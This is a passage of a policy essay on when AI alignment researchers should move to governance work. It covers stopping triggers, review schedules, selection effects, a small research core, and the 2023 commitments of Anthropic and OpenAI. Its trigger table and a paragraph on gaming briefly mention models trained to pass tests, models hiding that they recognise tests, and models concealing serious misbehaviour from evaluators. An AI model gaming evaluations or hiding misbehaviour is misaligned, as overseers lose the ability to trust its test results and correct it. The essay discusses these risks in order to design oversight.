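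Concern for reputation can also delay an exit. If able researchers tend to have better projects, dropping a project suggests low ability, so each researcher would rather wait until many others do the same. A field may then stay too long and leave in a rush when a few prominent researchers give up, even if those researchers' reasons don't apply to everyone else.

### Who is left

When people can choose where to work, those least hopeful about research tend to leave first. Suppose 100 alignment researchers each estimate the chance that alignment can be solved in time, and their estimates are normally distributed with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If everyone whose estimate is below 25% moves to governance, the average estimate is 15% among the 69 or so who leave and 31% among the 31 or so who stay.

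If pessimists about alignment move to governance while optimists stay in technical research, a survey of alignment researchers will show much more optimism than before, and a survey of governance staff will show pessimism, even if nobody has changed their mind. Each group will also have lost many of the colleagues most likely to notice its mistakes. Geoffrey Irving suspects that something like this has happened at AI companies, though nobody seems to have measured it. A funder could do so cheaply by surveying the same people every year, including those who have changed jobs.

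### Rules made in advance

A trigger is meant to protect a decision from these pressures by fixing it before anyone knows what the evidence will show. How well it does this may depend on who writes it. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to withdraw a failing product. Giving them better information hardly reduced their tendency to continue, and neither did letting them set their own stopping rule at the launch. A predetermined rule helped much more, and bringing in a new decision-maker helped slightly more than that, but nothing removed the bias completely.

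An alignment team that writes its own trigger for shifting to governance may therefore get little protection from it, perhaps because people who write a rule feel free to reinterpret it. A funder could instead ask the team what evidence would be informative, then write the trigger into the grant.

Even a well-chosen trigger will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a result has a 60% chance of appearing if alignment can't be solved in time and a 20% chance if it can. A field that leaves whenever the result appears will leave a solvable problem 20% of the time and stay with an unsolvable one 40% of the time. If it waits for two such independent results, it will leave a solvable problem only 4% of the time but stay with an unsolvable one 64% of the time. The better rule depends on which mistake would do more harm.

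People can also game a trigger they know about. A company that would lose money if its models failed a particular test has a reason to train them for that test, and a good score may then mean as little as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did. Keeping some tests secret helps, as long as the people running them don't depend on the company.

A field also needs separate thresholds for leaving research and returning to it, as in Dixit's band of inaction. Suppose good and bad results alternate, moving confidence in alignment back and forth between 27% and 20%. With a single threshold at 25%, the field would change direction after every result. If it left research below 15% and returned only above 35%, these results would not make it change direction.

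The disadvantage of separate thresholds is that they delay a field's return. A field that left at 15% would not return until new evidence had tripled the odds, which would take about three encouraging results of the size in this example. If such results came once a year, the field would be away for three years, which may be most of the time remaining.

### How often to review, and who should do it

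More frequent reviews don't necessarily bring faster decisions. In *A Behavioral Study on Abandonment Decisions in Multistage Projects*, Long, Nasiry and Wu (2020) had people manage an imaginary project that could gain or lose value at each stage. Those given a limited number of reviews were less likely than those who reviewed the project at every stage to continue when they should have abandoned it. One possible reason is that people who get bad news a little at a time get used to each loss before the next one.

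People in the experiment also gave up some good projects too early, and were most likely to quit near the middle. When reviews were limited, they were more inclined to review again after bad news than after good news. An extra review can be sensible, but people can also use one to put off an unwelcome decision. As Long explains in Wisconsin School of Business' *For Project Managers, Fewer Reviews Might Yield Timelier Decisions* (2018), the experiment had only one manager per project. In a research field, many people would have to agree, so the field might need more time between reviews or a stricter agenda.

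Infrequent reviews are harder to justify when a deadline is close. With yearly reviews, a field responds to new evidence six months late on average. At a deadline hazard of 0.2 a year, there is about a 10% chance that the dangerous technology arrives during those six months. At 0.92 a year, the highest rate implied by Lifland and colleagues' forecast, the chance is 37%, and quarterly reviews would reduce it to 11%. A reasonable compromise for AI might be two full reviews a year, with an extra one only if an event named in advance occurs.

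The experiments with executives suggest that someone new should make the decision at these reviews. But Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) found an exception in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* When the first information about a project was presented as real options, people who had made the original decision took later bad news more seriously and were less likely to persist with a failing project, so replacing them would have done harm.

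This is some reason to be less pessimistic than Adner and Levinthal, who doubted that firms would use their freedom to stop projects. A funder could tell researchers from the start that a grant is for finding out something specific, and that the next grant depends on what they find. It would be unwise to rely on this alone, because people in an experiment don't lose their jobs when they stop a project.

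Outside judges know less about the work than the researchers do, and a judge who works in governance may benefit if research closes. The best judges for alignment are probably technical experts whose income doesn't depend on the answer, including some who have left the field. There are few such people, and AI companies would have to show them unpublished results.

### Moving in steps and keeping a core

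A field can limit its mistakes by moving researchers gradually. If 10% of the remaining alignment researchers move to governance each year, 19% will have moved after two years and 41% after five. If the field learns after two years that alignment is tractable, about four-fifths of the researchers will still be working on it.

But if the opportunity for a treaty closes after three years, only 27% will have moved in time. The steps also have to be big enough to test governance work fairly, which may mean sending several people to one or two countries while the rest of the field stays where it is.

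However far a field moves toward governance, it can keep a small research core. In *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024) explain why this might be worthwhile. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, so he may settle on the worse one and never find out. In their model, the decision-maker can pursue one project while studying another. If she can devote even a tiny share of her attention to this study, she will end up with the better project in the long run.

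When one of the two projects is safe, the best rule still has a threshold. The decision-maker pursues the risky project if her confidence in it is above the threshold, and otherwise takes the safe one while studying the risky one with whatever attention she has free. Being able to study one project while pursuing another is most valuable when success rates, discount rates and initial beliefs are all moderate, so a field that is almost certain either way gains little from it.

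A small core of researchers may take a very long time to solve even a solvable problem. Suppose the whole field would solve it at a rate of 0.2 a year, and a core with a tenth of the people at a rate of 0.02. The core would need 35 years for an even chance of success. If the hazard rate for the technology's arrival is 20% a year, the core has only a 9% chance of solving the problem first.

A core that small also preserves the skills the field would need to rebuild. It can judge whether another group's claimed breakthrough is real, and it can look for proof that whole families of methods must fail. Such a proof would be valuable to treaty negotiators. If AI made each researcher ten times as productive, a tenth of the field could do as much research as all of it does now, and the core might become the field's best hope of a solution.

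The core is likely to consist of optimists, so outsiders need to check its assessment of its own progress. The core also needs protected funding, which malaria research lacked during the eradication campaign.

### Two commitments from 2023

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic one, where alignment proved intractable, Anthropic would gather evidence that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could stop people from building dangerous AI. In a slightly better situation, the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety. Anthropic warned that signs of such a scenario could be sudden and hard to spot.

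This was an unusual thing for an AI company to publish, and Anthropic was right to make restraint the response to bad news about alignment. But it didn't specify which results would be bad enough, when anyone would check, or who would decide. Anthropic has not declared the pessimistic scenario, and outsiders can't tell how close it has come to doing so.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports and rates the danger from its models, which works somewhat like a regular review. These ratings mostly concern existing models, whereas the 2023 essay was about whether alignment can be solved at all. Amodei has more recently said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That is closer to the old commitment, but it also leaves Anthropic to decide when the condition has been met.

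OpenAI made a more specific commitment in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the work. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human, and would count the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced the machine learning and safety communities.

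This commitment had a date and a test, so OpenAI could fail to meet it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, when both leaders left. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI moved the work to other teams, and nobody now has the job of announcing in July 2027 whether the company met its goal. Even in 2023, OpenAI had said little about what would happen if it failed, beyond hoping that the findings would help people plan.

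OpenAI's best-known research deadline today is March 2028, for a fully automated AI researcher. This is a capability goal, and reaching it without solving alignment would make the situation more dangerous. The capability limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026 are a better replacement because they depend on adequate safeguards, though they still lack a numerical threshold and an independent judge.

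A trigger therefore needs an owner who will probably still be in place when the time comes and can act on it. A funder can write a trigger into a grant agreement, and a legislature can write one into law. A company can make its own promise harder to abandon by giving an outside body the evidence and the right to publish its conclusions.

### Triggers for AI

The observations in the table are suggestions, with dates and numbers to make them precise enough to check. The strength of the evidence matters, as in the earlier ranking, but so does whether someone independent could confirm it in time. A funder might agree to move a tenth of its grants when one trigger occurs, and to reconsider how it divides all its money when two support the same shift.

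| Observation | Which way it points | How it could mislead | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, no method for supervising models on work that people can't judge has survived an outside team's attempts to break it | Towards restraint | A working method may be only months away | A government institute such as UK AISI, with academics who don't depend on the companies |
| Theory and experiments show that a main family of alignment methods fails above some level of ability | Away from that family, and towards restraint if no other family looks better | The theory's assumptions may not fit real models | Theorists who have no stake in either the method or its rivals |
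| The same training methods work for three generations of models, in tests the models don't recognise | Towards technical research | The models may have become better at hiding that they recognise a test | Evaluators with access to the models' internals |
| Two companies find serious misbehaviour that their models had hidden during tests | Towards restraint | Better detection may be the cause, which would be good news for research | Outside evaluators working inside the companies |
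| The United States and China begin to inspect each other's large data centres | Towards verification work, and towards alignment research that could use the extra time | Inspectors may see only the sites that each country declares | Technical staff from both governments, and independent analysts of satellite images |
| A major country gives a regulator the power to stop the training of a frontier model, and the regulator uses it | Towards governance work in other countries | The legislature may later weaken or postpone the law | Independent lawyers, using public records |
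| Several experienced and well-funded advocacy groups work for two years without winning a binding limit anywhere | Back towards technical research | An accident or an election may change the politics soon afterwards | Political scientists who don't depend on the groups' funders |
| Two forecasting groups that use different data expect AI to replace the best human researchers within a year | Towards work of either kind that can finish in time | Both groups may be reacting to the same temporary acceleration | Groups that measure AI progress directly, such as METR |

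<!-- For the editor: the researcher supplied no page on either company commitment. The accounts of Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety", OpenAI's Superalignment team, Leike's statement on leaving and the March 2028 goal come from general knowledge and need checking against the originals. No page measures the selection effect, so the section gives a worked example instead. The argument about reputation draws on a page marked as background only, which is therefore not named. -->
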